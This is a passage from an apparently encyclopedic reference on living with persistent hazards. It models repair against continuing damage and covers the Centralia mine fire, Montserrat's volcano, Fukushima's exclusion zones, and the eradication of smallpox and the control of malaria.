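The town could halve the loss to 150 by hiring enough crews to finish in five months. It could also halve it by strengthening the pipes beforehand, so that the supply fell only to 70% and still took ten months to recover. The measure puts speed of repair and strength on one scale, which is useful to someone dividing a budget between them. But it does not distinguish a deep, short loss from a shallow, long one. A hospital that needs at least half its normal supply would run short for about 25 days if the town relied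 on extra crews, and never if the town had strengthened the pipes.

The formula assumes one shock and a finite recovery time. In Christchurch, the February earthquake came before the city had repaired the damage from September, so the line dropped again before it reached 100%. An assessor can still add up the combined area, at least if the shocks eventually stop. If a hazard keeps destroying part of what crews repair, the line may never reach 100%, and then t₁ does not exist. The total loss then depends on when the assessor stops counting. A water system that stays at 80% loses 20 percentage-point-months every month, which adds up to 300 after 15 months and 600 after 30.

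### Repair against continuing damage

For a persistent hazard, it is more useful to ask what level of function people can keep up. The following formula is an illustration devised for this reference, and its rates are invented. Let Q now be the share of function that is working, between 0 and 1. The repair rate, r, is the share of lost function that crews restore per month, and the damage rate, h, is the share of working function that the hazard destroys per month. Then

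dQ/dt = r(1 − Q) − hQ

When much of the system is broken, there is a lot to repair and little left to destroy, so Q rises. When nearly all of it works, the reverse is true. Q stops changing when repair equals damage, that is, when r(1 − Q) = hQ, which gives

Q = r / (r + h)

| Repair rate (per month) | Damage rate (per month) | Function settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 83% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 25% |
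| 0.50 | 0.75 | 40% |
| 0.25 | 0.375 | 40% |

The rates apply continuously, so a damage rate of 0.75 would destroy about 53% of the working function, not 75%, in a month without repairs. With a low damage rate, the system settles at 83% of full function and most daily life can go on, although recovery in Bruneau's sense never finishes. With the high rate, the same crews keep only a quarter of the system working.

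In the last two rows of the table, doubling the repair rate and halving the damage rate have the same effect on the final level, because only the ratio between them matters. Whether a town should hire repair crews or build defences then depends on which costs less, so a recovery plan that covers only repair is incomplete.

The formula also shows a weakness of return time. After a further shock, the gap between Q and its settled level shrinks at the rate r + h, so it halves every 2.3 months when the damage rate is 0.05 and every three weeks when the damage rate is 0.75. The system with the higher damage rate therefore scores better on return time, even though its settled level is only 25%.

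Several of the model's assumptions are unrealistic. Its rates are constant, but at bombed factories and power stations, repair crews learn, spare parts run out and the enemy changes targets. It also assumes that repair rises in proportion to the damage, as though the number of crews grew with it. In the besieged town described earlier, builders could repair only 100 homes a month, however many were in ruins.

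The formula's most serious omission is a tipping point. It assumes that repair crews get their food, fuel and power from outside the damaged system, so function never falls to zero while any repair continues. If the crews instead depend on the system they are repairing, and the repair rate is therefore 0.25 multiplied by Q, function settles at 80% when the damage rate is 0.05, close to the earlier answer. But at any damage rate of 0.25 or more, function falls towards zero, including at 0.75, where the original formula gives 25%. Once function reaches zero, it stays there even if the damage stops, until someone outside provides the first repairs.

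### Who has to be resilient

Resilience has also become a goal of public policy. Lindseth's *The Pre-History of Resilience in Ecological Research* connects its use as a standard for critical systems to Holling's 1973 article. It cites *Brittle Power*, in which Amory and L. Hunter Lovins called for a "design science of resilience" and credited Holling. Governments now ask households and neighbourhoods to be resilient too, which has drawn a political objection.

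The objection is that such policies accept the hazard and shift the burden to the people exposed to it. Suppose that algae from the turbid lake foul a town's drinking water, and the council hands out filters and leaflets on storing water. The town copes better, but the farms upstream save money by continuing to spread fertiliser. In terms of the formula, the council has treated the damage rate as fixed and asked residents to raise the repair rate. Lowering the damage rate might bring the town to the same level of function, but the burden would fall on the farms instead of the residents. A town that copes well may also find it harder to persuade anyone to stop the pollution.

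Part of the theory is open to this criticism. Walker and colleagues argue that people can confine losses of resilience to small scales, where the losses do less social and environmental harm. Folke and colleagues likewise see small transformations as support for larger systems. This may be sound advice for the region, but the losses and changes would happen in particular villages, whose residents may not agree to them.

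One reply is that the theory never required people to accept a hazard. Walker and colleagues write that "resilience is not always a good thing", because a harmful arrangement can also be resilient, and people then have to overcome its resilience. Their remedy for the lake includes changing how farmers use the land. They also recognise that groups at different levels disagree about which states are desirable. A second, practical reply is that nobody can remove some hazards, at least for now, and people have to live with them in the meantime. A family with foul water needs a filter now, even if the council is about to take the farms to court.

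The reply is a sound defence of the theory, but it does not justify every policy that uses the word "resilience". The council's filters are a reasonable stopgap while it also acts against the runoff. The critics' objection applies if the filters are the whole plan, especially if the residents had no part in choosing it. Where no one can yet reduce the damage rate, as with some contaminated land, the dispute is about who pays for living with the hazard and whether those people can afford to leave.

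## When the hazard stays in place: contamination, long eruptions and mine fires

Towns facing radioactive soil, a volcano that stays active or a burning coal seam have taken decades to recover, and some never have. Yet these should be the easiest persistent hazards to plan for, because they do not react to what people do.

### Emergencies without an all-clear

In 1985 the sociologists Stephen Couch and Steve Kroll-Smith identified what later researchers call the chronic technological disaster, a human-made disaster that develops slowly, is hard to detect and threatens people's health for years. Phase models fit it badly because part of the population stays in the warning, threat and impact stages and never reaches the rest of the eight that Powell listed in 1954. Penn State's *Overcoming Disaster*, which describes a book of essays the two men edited in 1991, gives the example of a town that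 looks unchanged but whose water is no longer safe to drink. Residents often cannot leave because nobody will buy their houses.

In 1973 Kai Erikson, a sociologist at Yale, visited coal towns in West Virginia where a dam full of mining waste had burst, destroying about 550 homes and killing more than 100 people. The American Scholar's *A Newer Species of Trouble* follows his fieldwork from there to a mercury spill in Canada, a petroleum leak in Colorado and the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. Erikson argued that toxic emergencies never get an all-clear. People can see when floodwater has drained away, but a poison may already be in their bodies. According to *Society and Technological Risks*, which draws on Erikson and two other sociologists, toxic injuries have no definable end, so victims can never know when they are safe from further damage.

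The Government of Canada's *Addressing Psychosocial Factors Through Capacity Building*, a guide for managers of contaminated sites, warns that people often still feel threatened even after the contaminant is gone.

### Keeping people and the hazard apart

Where nobody can remove the hazard, officials try to keep people away from it. They draw an exclusion zone, where the public may not enter or live, set a threshold below which people may return, and monitor which places exceed it. Then they either clean the land or move the residents and compensate them for what they leave behind. These measures depend on residents trusting whoever declares a place safe, because radiation and carbon monoxide are invisible and few households can measure them.

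### Centralia: moving the town instead of putting out the fire

The fire under Centralia, a coal-mining borough in Pennsylvania, was discovered in May 1962. By the most widely accepted account, borough workers burned rubbish at the town dump before a public holiday, and the fire spread to the mines below. According to the Pennsylvania Department of Environmental Protection's *The Centralia Mine Fire*, crews tried to stop it by pouring in water, covering the ground with clay, digging trenches and filling mine passages with sand, crushed rock and ash. The fire kept burning, partly because coal can smoulder with as little as 1–2% oxygen. Crews have drilled more than 2,000 boreholes since 1966, most of them to locate, monitor or control the fire. But in Popular Science's *Scorched Earth*, the coal-fire researcher Glenn Stracher asks who can know which of the miles of underground passages are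 burning.

The decision to leave was largely about money. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Borough of Centralia, Columbia County* puts spending on fire control at $3.3 million by 1978, with limited results. A federal study in 1983 estimated that extinguishing the fire would cost $663 million. Congress instead provided $42 million to buy people out, and between 1985 and 1991 the authorities bought 545 homes and businesses. The state paid an average of about $52,000 per household, based on the value of similar houses in nearby communities, so owners could leave without having to find a buyer for a house above a mine fire.

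The buyout was voluntary at first, and residents disagreed about it. They formed at least seven activist groups, some to save the town and others to press for relocation. Couch and Kroll-Smith argue that members of such groups must share a sense of risk and also agree about who is responsible and what to do. In Centralia, people could reasonably disagree even about the risk. Many houses were not near the fire, but toxic gas could travel through old tunnels and cracks in the rock to basements anywhere above the mines.

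The town had 1,100 residents when the fire began. In 1992 the authorities turned to compulsory purchase for the last 53 properties. The owners and the borough fought this in court and had lost by the end of 1995, but five owners were still in legal proceedings in January 2012.

By then the fire had affected about 400 acres, and the department estimated that it could burn for more than a century. Tests in 2008 found that the outdoor air in Centralia met all clean-air standards, but the department says that people probably cannot rebuild even after the fire cools. Burnt-out ground can collapse, expose fresh coal and catch fire again, so nobody can guarantee that the fire in the mines is over.

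### Montserrat: a zone that outlasted the eruption

Montserrat, a British territory in the Caribbean, had decades of warning about its volcano, the Soufrière Hills. Discover Montserrat's *Volcano Still Active, But Creating New Opportunities for Montserrat, Says MVO Director* (2026) reports a talk in which Graham Ryan, director of the island's volcano observatory, reviewed the record. Earthquakes shook the island in the 1890s, 1930s and 1960s, and scientists repeatedly advised building critical infrastructure in the safer north. After Hurricane Hugo damaged more than 90% of the island's buildings in 1989, much of the rebuilding took place in Plymouth, the capital, close to the volcano. The volcano began erupting six years later and destroyed the town.

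The authorities on Montserrat evacuated two-thirds of the island and divided it into zones by risk. In the spring of 1997, the Montserrat Volcano Observatory warned people not to enter the most dangerous zone "under any circumstances". On 25 June that year, pyroclastic flows, which are fast avalanches of hot gas and rock, swept through evacuated areas in the east and killed 19 people. An exclusion zone cuts people off from their houses and fields, which gives them a reason to go back.

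The population fell from about 10,500 to about 2,500. It has since recovered to around 5,000 through migration from elsewhere in the Caribbean, so many of the residents are new.

The eruption officially ended in 2010. In November 2026 the observatory reported that unrest was still declining, according to Discover Montserrat's *Soufrière Hills Volcano Continues to Show Declining Levels of Unrest, MVO Reports* (2026). But a large, hot lava dome remains and could still cause explosions and pyroclastic flows, and heavy rain can set off mudflows. Zone V, which includes Plymouth, is closed to the public, and anyone who enters risks prosecution.

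Keeping a zone closed through sixteen quiet years requires careful explanation, but the observatory and its scientific advisers have described the risk differently. In its weekly report for May 2026, quoted in Discover Montserrat's *MVO Says Volcano Activity Remains Low Following Recent Earthquakes* (2026), the observatory warned that flows "can occur at any time without warning". Six months earlier, its advisers had called flows reaching the lower slopes "highly unlikely to occur without warning signs", in a statement reproduced in Discover Montserrat's *Preliminary Statement on the Soufrière Hills Volcano from SAC 30* (2025). Both can be true, since an unlikely event is still possible, but they give residents quite different impressions.

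Ryan's figures are harder to reconcile. He gave a 15.6% chance of significant volcanic activity within a year and about a 48% chance of renewed activity within 30 years. If the yearly chance were constant, a 48% chance over 30 years would mean only about 2% a year. The two figures may describe different kinds of activity, or scientists may expect the danger to fade quickly. Without an explanation, a landowner deciding whether to invest near the zone cannot tell which figure to use.

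Monitoring does allow some use of the closed land. Caribbean National Weekly's *Several earthquakes recorded at Montserrat's Soufriere Hills Volcano* reported that the observatory detected 93 earthquakes in about 90 minutes in December 2024, which led to temporary restrictions near the volcano. Companies mine volcanic sand and gravel for export, and the buried capital attracts tourists. Exploration wells have shown enough geothermal capacity for one to two megawatts of electricity, close to the island's normal demand. This is transformation in the sense used in the previous section, because the island cannot have its old capital back and is looking for ways to earn a living from the volcano.

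### Fukushima: a threshold and a slow return

In March 2011 a tsunami caused three reactors to melt down at the Fukushima No. 1 nuclear plant in Japan. The authorities use a radiation level of 3.8 microsieverts an hour as the threshold for an evacuation order. A sievert is a unit of radiation dose that reflects the likely harm to the body. The threshold comes from a yearly limit of 20 millisieverts, on the assumption that a person spends eight hours a day outdoors and sixteen in a wooden house that blocks 60% of the radiation:

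3.8 × (8 + 0.4 × 16) × 365 ≈ 20,000 microsieverts, or 20 millisieverts

At the same reading, a person's dose depends on how long they spend outdoors. By this formula, a farmer who spends 14 hours a day outdoors would receive about 25 millisieverts a year, and an office worker who spends one hour outdoors about 14.

The limit is disputed. International advisers recommend a range of 20 to 100 millisieverts for emergencies, and the government chose the bottom of it. Its long-term goal is 1 millisievert a year. Critics object that an emergency limit should not decide when families can go home, especially families with children. Any added cancer risk at such doses is too small to detect reliably, so measurements cannot settle how much uncertain risk is reasonable, or for whom.

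Land in Fukushima can stay closed to habitation after radiation falls below the government's threshold of 3.8 microsieverts an hour. Adnkronos' *70 Pct of Fukushima Now Sees Radiation Levels near National Average* (2026) reports that the area above this threshold shrank from 608 square kilometres in 2011 to 7.4 in 2025. Levels fell sharply on building plots and farmland but much less in forests, which are difficult to clean. In December 2025, about 309 square kilometres remained closed, roughly 40 times the area above the threshold. Before a district can reopen, crews also have to clean the land, and officials have to restore services and agree to lift the order.

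Cleaning proceeds in small patches where former residents want to live again. In Okuma, one of the plant's two host towns, the area set aside for this grew from 60 hectares in 2023 to 570 by March 2026, according to *Decontamination* by Japan's Ministry of the Environment. In Futaba, the other host town, The Japan Times (2025) reported that residents of some areas could now enter their homes without permission but not stay overnight. Okuma eased its entry rules in June 2026, according to Jiji Press' *Fukushima Town Eases Entry Restrictions in Contaminated Areas* (2026). Crews scrape up the soil, which still contains the radioactive caesium, and take it to a storage site in Okuma and Futaba, so these towns hold waste from other places as well as their own.

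Few people have returned, even to districts that are legally open. The government partly lifted the evacuation order for Futaba in August 2022. Asia News Network's *Reopened municipalities in Japan's Fukushima lure new residents* later reported 193 residents, 2.7% of the number before the disaster. Just over half were newcomers, so about 1.2% of the former population had come back. In Okuma, newcomers made up around 70% of residents. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Small Areas Reopen near Fukushima Nuclear Plant, Few Return* reported that when two districts of nearby Tomioka reopened after 12 years, just over 50 of about 2,500 registered residents had returned or said they would.

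Fear of radiation is only part of the reason evacuees have stayed away. Tomioka lacked jobs, shops and infrastructure, and a child who was ten at the time of the accident was an adult when Futaba reopened. Adnkronos' *15 Years On* (2026) describes medical care as key to the evacuees' return and reports a plan for a hospital of about 250 beds in Okuma. A new school there has already attracted families. The prefecture expects the population of the surrounding county to more than double, largely because a research institute and the dismantling of the plant will bring in workers. A town can regain population and services in this way even if most of the people who lost their homes stay away.

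### Whose word people accept

Trust also takes longer to recover than the land does. At the peak, 55 countries and regions restricted Japanese food imports, and five still did in November 2025, according to FPCJ (2026), a Japanese centre for foreign journalists. These governments could test the food themselves, but households near a contaminated site usually have to rely on the authority that failed to prevent the accident or the company that caused it.

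*Chronic environmental contamination* (2021), a review of research on the psychological effects, found that stress was most likely among people who blamed contamination for health problems and whose concerns the responsible institutions had dismissed. The finding comes from qualitative studies, so it does not measure how much a better response would help. But it suggests that even an accurate safety announcement can do harm if officials treat the people who question it as foolish.

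At Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built on buried chemical waste, residents organised to protect first the value of their homes and later their families' health. They won when the government declared the area uninhabitable and paid for them to move. Reassurance about the danger could not have given them the means to leave.

### Somewhere safe to go

All these recoveries needed safe land elsewhere. Centralia's residents could move to nearby towns, Montserrat's could move to the north of the island, and the land still closed at Fukushima is only about 2% of the prefecture. In terms of the earlier formula, officials give up nearly all function inside the closed area so that the damage rate outside it falls close to zero. The losses grow with the share of land closed. Montserrat gave up two-thirds of its land and, at the lowest point, had lost about three-quarters of its people.

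The hazard also has to stay in place, or move slowly enough for people to keep ahead of it. The Centralia fire advanced an average of 50 to 75 feet a year, and flooded or worked-out mines block its path to the next large town. At Fukushima, wind spread the contamination across the countryside while the reactors were releasing it, so officials could draw lasting boundaries only after most of it had settled on the ground.

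Soviet authorities took the same approach on a larger scale after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Ukraine, in 1986. They evacuated about 116,000 people that year, mostly from within 30 kilometres of the plant, and governments later moved more than 200,000 others. The zone is still closed to ordinary settlement after forty years, though it was never completely empty. Staff ran the plant's other reactors until 2000, and some villagers, most of them elderly, went home without permission and stayed. Russian troops occupied the zone for several weeks in 2022, and in February 2025 a drone blew a hole in the steel shelter over the ruined reactor. The fence and the shelter protect people from material that stays in place, but they cannot stop an army from disturbing it.

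## Eradicating a disease or controlling it: smallpox and malaria

An infection travels with the people who carry it, so closing off land does much less good than it does against the caesium at Chernobyl. But unlike contamination in soil, a disease persists only if infections cause new ones before they end, so stopping all transmission removes the hazard. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, committed in 1955 to eradicating malaria and in 1959 to eradicating smallpox. The last natural case of smallpox occurred in 1977. Malaria still kills about 600,000 people a year, and in many countries it came back after spraying had almost removed it.

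### What counts as success

In *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*, Dowdle set out definitions from a 1997 scientific workshop. The definitions differ in how far people have reduced the disease, over what area, and whether they can stop working against it.

| Term | Meaning | Must measures continue? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Disease held to a locally acceptable level | Yes | Diarrhoeal diseases |
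| Elimination of disease | No cases of illness in a defined area | Yes | Tetanus in newborns |
| Elimination of infection | No infections in a defined area | Yes, to keep the infection out | Measles, polio |
| Eradication | No infections anywhere, permanently | No | Smallpox |
| Extinction | The agent no longer exists in nature or in laboratories | No | None |

Tetanus shows why the list separates disease from infection. The bacteria live in soil, where nobody can get rid of them, but vaccinating mothers protects their babies.

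Officials also use looser terms. According to *Towards the endgame and beyond*, "elimination as a public health issue" can mean fewer than one case of leprosy per 10,000 people, so some of the disease remains. The malaria planners of the 1950s spoke of eradicating the disease from a single country, which is elimination on Dowdle's list. A country that has eliminated an infection must still guard against it as long as travellers can bring it back.

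### How many people have to be immune

The basic reproduction number, R₀, is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. If a share p of the population is immune, each case infects fewer people:

Rₑ = R₀ × (1 − p)

Suppose that R₀ is 5. With nobody immune, one case leads to 5, then 25, then 125. If 60% of people are immune, each case still infects two others and the outbreak keeps growing. At 80%, each case infects exactly one other, and above 80% the outbreak shrinks. The critical share is the value of p at which Rₑ equals 1:

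p = 1 − 1/R₀ = 1 − 1/5 = 80%

For a disease with an R₀ of 15, it would be about 93%.

Raising immunity well above the critical share makes cases fall faster. With an R₀ of 5 and 90% of people immune, each case infects half a person on average, and 1,000 cases fall to about one after ten rounds of infection. With 85% immune, the same decline takes 24 rounds.

The formula assumes that immunity is spread evenly. A country can reach 80% on average while some villages have only 40%, and in those villages each case would still infect three people. The formula also gives the share of people who must be immune, so if the vaccine fails in one person out of ten, health workers have to vaccinate 89% of the population to make 80% immune.

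### Ending smallpox

Smallpox infected an estimated 50 million people a year in the 1950s, according to *Digitization of Historical Data from Somalia’s Last Smallpox Outbreaks 1976-1977*. Its more dangerous strain typically killed 16% to 25% of the unvaccinated people who caught it.

WHO began its smallpox campaign with mass vaccination and advised every country to vaccinate at least 80% of its people. Cohen (2019), in *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, reviewed 118 publications on the campaign and found that WHO later raised this target to 100%, then replaced it with a different strategy. Smallpox had kept spreading among unvaccinated groups in places with high overall coverage. National programmes had also tended to judge themselves by the number of vaccinations given, which is a poor measure of whether the disease is still spreading.

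Under the new strategy, called surveillance and containment, health workers looked for cases and vaccinated around them. *Smallpox* gives the procedure:

1. Search teams went from village to village and followed up rumours of a rash. When outbreaks had become few, laboratories confirmed each suspected case.
2. The programme isolated the patient at or near home, supplied food, and hired a guard to stay day and night until the scabs had fallen off.
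3. Vaccinators treated everyone who had been in contact with the patient since the illness began, then the neighbours, then the residents of villages within 5 kilometres. They drew maps and made a census of the houses so that they would miss nobody.
4. Officials telegraphed or phoned the places where the patient had probably caught the disease and those the patient had visited since.

This needed far less vaccine because the same 80% threshold applied only to a few contacts whom the team could name. If one patient would have infected five people, the team had to protect or isolate more than four of them, on average, before they passed the disease on. Teams also had time to do this, because smallpox symptoms usually appeared 10 to 14 days after infection.

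Many governments resisted the change. In India the main difficulty was persuading national and state health authorities that containment worked better than mass vaccination, according to *Smallpox Eradication*. Eventually more than 150,000 field workers were searching there at one time, and they found thousands of unrecorded outbreaks.

The smallpox campaign also had the support of both the United States and the Soviet Union, despite the Cold War. WHO's Director-General expected it to fail, and reportedly wanted an American in charge so that the United States would be blamed if it did.

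The last smallpox outbreaks occurred among nomads in the Ogaden desert, while Ethiopia and Somalia were fighting over land. Health workers identified more than 3,000 cases before they contained the disease. The last person to catch it naturally, Ali Maow Maalin, fell ill in the Somali port of Merca in October 1977. An eradication campaign can therefore finish in a war zone, though it needs teams who can reach every patient.

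### Why smallpox was a good target

Almost everyone who could pass on smallpox had a rash that a villager could recognise. The virus did not persist in people who seemed well, and it had no animal host from which it could return. One dose of vaccine gave long-lasting protection and left a mark on the skin that showed even an untrained worker whether it had taken. Factories could also produce the vaccine quickly. *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era* names these features as the main reasons for success. The vaccine also had to remain potent on the journey to remote villages. Many early supplies were unstable, so WHO set quality standards and tested batches.

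Yellow fever shows how an animal host can hinder eradication. In 1915 the Rockefeller Foundation's health commission proposed eradicating the disease worldwide, but in the mid-1930s researchers found that the virus also lived in wild animals. The campaign then turned to eliminating the mosquito that spread the disease in the cities of the Americas.

Dowdle cautions against treating such features as fixed, because a disease that nobody can eradicate today may become a candidate for eradication once researchers invent a better vaccine or test.

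### Proving that nothing is left

Eradicating a disease saves money only if people are confident enough that it is gone to stop vaccinating. Smallpox officials therefore had to show that the disease was absent, which is harder than finding it. *The Certification of Eradication*, a chapter in a history of the campaign, explains how they did this.

To be certified free of smallpox, a country had to go at least two years without a case while it kept searching actively. Its health ministry then wrote a detailed report, and a commission of independent foreign experts checked it, travelling wherever they chose. WHO used outsiders because people might think it had a stake in the answer. Searchers examined people for pockmarks, investigated chickenpox cases that might be smallpox, kept registers of rumours and offered rewards for reports of real cases. According to *The Role of Research in Viral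 Disease Eradication and Elimination Programs*, workers also collected tens of thousands of specimens from people with fever and a rash.

The choice of two years was arbitrary, but experience supported it. In Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, searchers discovered outbreaks after officials thought transmission had stopped, but the longest delay was 34 weeks. Smallpox would also have needed an unbroken chain of hundreds of cases to survive unseen for two years. Such a chain would have run out of people to infect in a remote valley, and someone would have noticed it in a city.

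The system missed outbreaks in China in the mid-1960s, which began when traditional practitioners deliberately infected people with smallpox material to make them immune. WHO learned of them only in 1984. The outbreaks had ended before the World Health Assembly declared smallpox eradicated on 8 May 1980, so they did not undermine the declaration. They do show that a lack of reported cases from a government was not enough to establish that a country was free of smallpox.

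The smallpox virus still exists. In 1978, a year after the last natural case, it caused an outbreak in Birmingham, England, where a university laboratory was working with it. The planners had decided not to make the destruction of all laboratory stocks a condition of eradication, because nobody could search every freezer in the world. In 1996 the World Health Assembly, the meeting of WHO's member states, set 1999 as the date for destroying the known stocks, but they were not destroyed. Two official repositories remain, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and at the VECTOR laboratory in Russia. WHO inspected the Atlanta site in April and May 2026 and found nothing that needed immediate correction (WHO, 2026). In Dowdle's terms, smallpox is eradicated but not extinct. Vaccination could stop because what remained was the much smaller job of guarding and inspecting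 the stocks.

### The campaign against malaria

Malaria parasites pass from person to person through mosquitoes, and people with some immunity can carry the parasites without feeling ill. The planners of the 1950s had no vaccine, but they had the insecticide DDT. Many malaria mosquitoes rest on an indoor wall after biting, and DDT sprayed on the wall kept killing them for six months or more.

A mathematical model by the malariologist George Macdonald further strengthened the case for DDT by showing that shortening the lives of adult mosquitoes reduces transmission far more than reducing their numbers. Halving the number of mosquitoes halves transmission. Shortening their lives has a larger effect because the parasite has to develop inside a mosquito for roughly ten days before the insect can pass it on. If 90% of mosquitoes survive each day, about 35% live that long. If spraying cuts daily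 survival to 70%, only about 3% do, a twelvefold reduction.

The World Health Assembly approved the Global Malaria Eradication Programme in 1955. Its planners were in a hurry because mosquitoes in Greece had become resistant to DDT by 1951, after only a few years of use. Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso (2011), in *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme*, report that supporters used this as an argument for starting at once, before the insecticide stopped working. Karunaweera, Galappaththy and Wirth (2014), in *On the road to eliminate malaria in Sri Lanka*, describe the plan that followed, which had four phases:

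1. Preparation. The country set up a national malaria service.
2. Attack. Teams sprayed every house in the malarious areas for about four years, until surveys found fewer than 0.5 cases per 1,000 people a year.
3. Consolidation. Spraying stopped, and health workers searched for the remaining cases and treated them before they could spread. If three years passed without a locally caught case, the area counted as free of malaria.
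4. Maintenance. The ordinary health service took over and watched for returning cases until the whole world was free of the disease.

The malaria eradication plan worked in places that already had good health services. Nájera and colleagues credit it with considerably reducing the area affected by malaria, though mostly where control was already going well. It largely left out tropical Africa, where everyone involved knew they had no adequate method for dealing with the disease.

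Elsewhere the malaria programme suffered because managers assumed they already had all the knowledge they needed. They dropped older measures such as draining marshes and at first considered antimalarial drugs unnecessary. WHO trained new staff to apply a standard plan because experienced malariologists kept adapting it to local conditions. Its expert committee had wanted local judgement to decide when spraying should stop, but managers asked for precise figures and then treated them as automatic thresholds. Mosquitoes in southern Mexico began avoiding sprayed surfaces, and doctors confirmed in 1960 that some parasites could survive chloroquine, the main drug.

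The United States, which had supplied more than 85% of WHO's special malaria fund, stopped contributing in 1963. In 1969 the World Health Assembly accepted that many countries could not eradicate malaria soon and should control it instead, while keeping eradication as the ultimate goal. Some major donors, including UNICEF, then moved their money from malaria to general health programmes.

### Sri Lanka's 17 cases

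Sri Lanka, then called Ceylon, seemed the ideal place for the plan. It is an island with one main malaria mosquito, which does not transmit the disease very efficiently. The post could carry a blood sample from anywhere in the country to the central laboratory within 24 hours, and the law required doctors to report cases promptly. The figures below come from *Malaria resurgence* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2012), Karunaweera and colleagues, and two other histories, *Epochal changes in the association between malaria epidemics and El Niño* and *Malaria Control and Elimination in Sri Lanka*.

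| Year | Cases | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 2.8 million | DDT spraying had begun the year before |
| 1953 | 91,990 | Spraying covered the malarious areas |
| 1963 | 17 (11 caught abroad) | Spraying stopped in April, except around jungle areas |
| 1964 | 150 | Teams had resumed spraying only where cases appeared |
| 1969 | about 538,000 | Epidemic; first discovery of DDT resistance |
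| 1987 | 680,000 | One of several later epidemics |
| 2012 | 23 caught locally | No locally caught cases from November |

Sri Lanka had followed the plan, including the instruction to stop spraying, but the surveillance that was supposed to replace spraying failed. Cases rose clearly for four years without a response. People were also moving around the country to mine and farm, and money and political interest had dwindled as the disease declined. Resistance is a less likely trigger, since nobody found it until the epidemic was at its height, although it may have gone unnoticed earlier. Karunaweera and colleagues say the exact cause is unclear, because few documents and no samples of the parasites or mosquitoes survive from those years.

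Sri Lanka then spent decades controlling malaria before eliminating it in 2012, and WHO certified the elimination in 2016. This time the country combined rapid diagnosis and treatment with selective mosquito control, and it kept up rigorous surveillance while cases were few. A plan launched in 2008 aimed to eliminate one of the island's two malaria parasites by 2012 and the other by 2014, but civil war kept the north and east out of the plan until 2009. In 2011, 99 of the remaining 124 cases were members of the security forces doing postwar rehabilitation and reconstruction work in those regions.

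### Why malaria comes back

Cohen and colleagues examined how common such reversals had been. They defined a resurgence as a rising trend in malaria, lasting more than one season, in a place where control had previously reduced it. In August 2011 they searched several databases for work in English, French or Spanish, screened 927 records and kept 208 reports. These described 75 resurgences in 61 countries between the 1930s and the 2000s. Two reviewers sorted the suggested causes in each report.

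| Suggested cause (most events had several) | Events out of 75 |
|---|---|
| Weakened control programme | 68 (91%) |
| Conditions more favourable to transmission | 44 (59%) |
| Technical problems, mainly drug or insecticide resistance | 24 (32%) |

Lack of money was the most common reason programmes weakened, and reports cited it for about half of the resurgences. In India, malaria had fallen to about 100,000 cases by 1965. When American supplies of DDT ended, the country fell more than 30% short of what it needed, and by 1976 it had 6 million cases. In the highlands of western Kenya, spraying had cut infection to 2% or less, but continuing it would have cost as much as the district's entire health budget, so the authorities stopped. Zanzibar's ruler ended a successful programme because he believed that Africans were "malaria-proof".

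As people see fewer cases, it becomes harder to justify the spending that keeps the number low, which Cohen and colleagues call an "out of sight, out of mind" paradox. Spraying does not change the underlying R₀, which depends on mosquitoes, climate and housing, so malaria returns to its old level when spraying stops. In Garki, Nigeria, the share of people infected rose from under 5% back to about 50% soon after a trial ended. Malaria is resilient in the sense used earlier for lakes and towns.

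Development and rebuilding can also raise malaria transmission. Dams in Sri Lanka left pools in the riverbeds downstream where mosquitoes bred, and sugar plantations in Swaziland brought workers from Mozambique, some of them probably infected, into a district that suited mosquitoes. Changes in land use or industry played a part in 19 of the 75 resurgences.

The evidence for these causes is limited, since only 45 of the 273 suggested causes, or 16%, came with detailed analysis. Weakened programmes made up 60% of those 45, so the broad finding holds, but on a much smaller base. Cohen and colleagues did not test the claims, and several of them worked for an organisation with funding to support national malaria programmes. Their review collected only resurgences, but they cite a list of 50 programmes that had eliminated malaria, only four of which appear in the review. Most of the resurgences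 therefore happened in places that had reduced malaria without eliminating it. According to *Resurgent and delayed malaria*, resurgence is avoidable if transmission has fallen substantially or people have much better access to diagnosis and treatment, provided these measures continue.

### Paying once or paying for ever

The economic case for eradication is that it costs a lot for a limited time and then saves money for ever, whereas control must be paid for every year. The savings depend on eliminating the infection everywhere. If it persists in one country, every other country has to keep guarding against it, and the money spent on the last push will only have improved control for a time.

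Whether an eradication campaign is worth its cost depends on its chance of success, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose control costs $100 million a year indefinitely, and a ten-year eradication campaign costs $250 million a year, after which all spending stops if it succeeds. Economists discount future costs, counting them for less than present ones. At a discount rate of 3% a year, endless control costs $3.3 billion in today's money, a successful campaign costs $2.1 billion, and a campaign that fails and reverts to control costs $4.6 billion. On spending alone, the campaign is worth trying if its chance of success is above about 52%. At a discount rate of 5%, the chance must be above about 94%.

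Counting lives saved would strengthen the case for eradication, and for most diseases they matter more than the budget. But Dowdle reported that the 1997 workshop could not settle whether or how to discount future benefits, the choice that affects the answer most. *The feasibility of eliminating podoconiosis*, a paper on a disabling swelling of the legs, raises the common objection that elimination campaigns may draw money and staff away from other diseases. Supporters reply that a clear goal attracts money that would not otherwise have gone to health.

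Smallpox eradication was easier to negotiate than most such efforts because rich countries gained directly from ending the disease in poor ones. Once it was gone, every country could drop routine vaccination and stop requiring travellers to be vaccinated. Donors in cooler countries gain much less from fighting malaria. Cohen and colleagues recommend funding malaria control as governments fund childhood vaccination, as a routine cost that continues when nobody is ill. A country may eventually be able to stop its control measures, because better housing and health care can lower R₀ itself, but that takes decades.

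### Malaria and polio after the aid cuts

There were about 282 million malaria cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024, according to WHO's *World Malaria Report 2025* as summarised in TRT World's *New tools against malaria save 1M lives but threats persist, WHO says*. That is about 9 million more cases than in 2023. Yet 47 countries are now certified malaria-free, and the number of countries with endemic malaria fell from 108 in 2000 to 80 in 2024, according to The ICIR's *Nigeria leads as global malaria deaths rise to 610,000* (2026). More countries with little malaria are eliminating it, but Africa, which has about 95% of the deaths, is off track. Drug and insecticide resistance is making both elimination and control harder.

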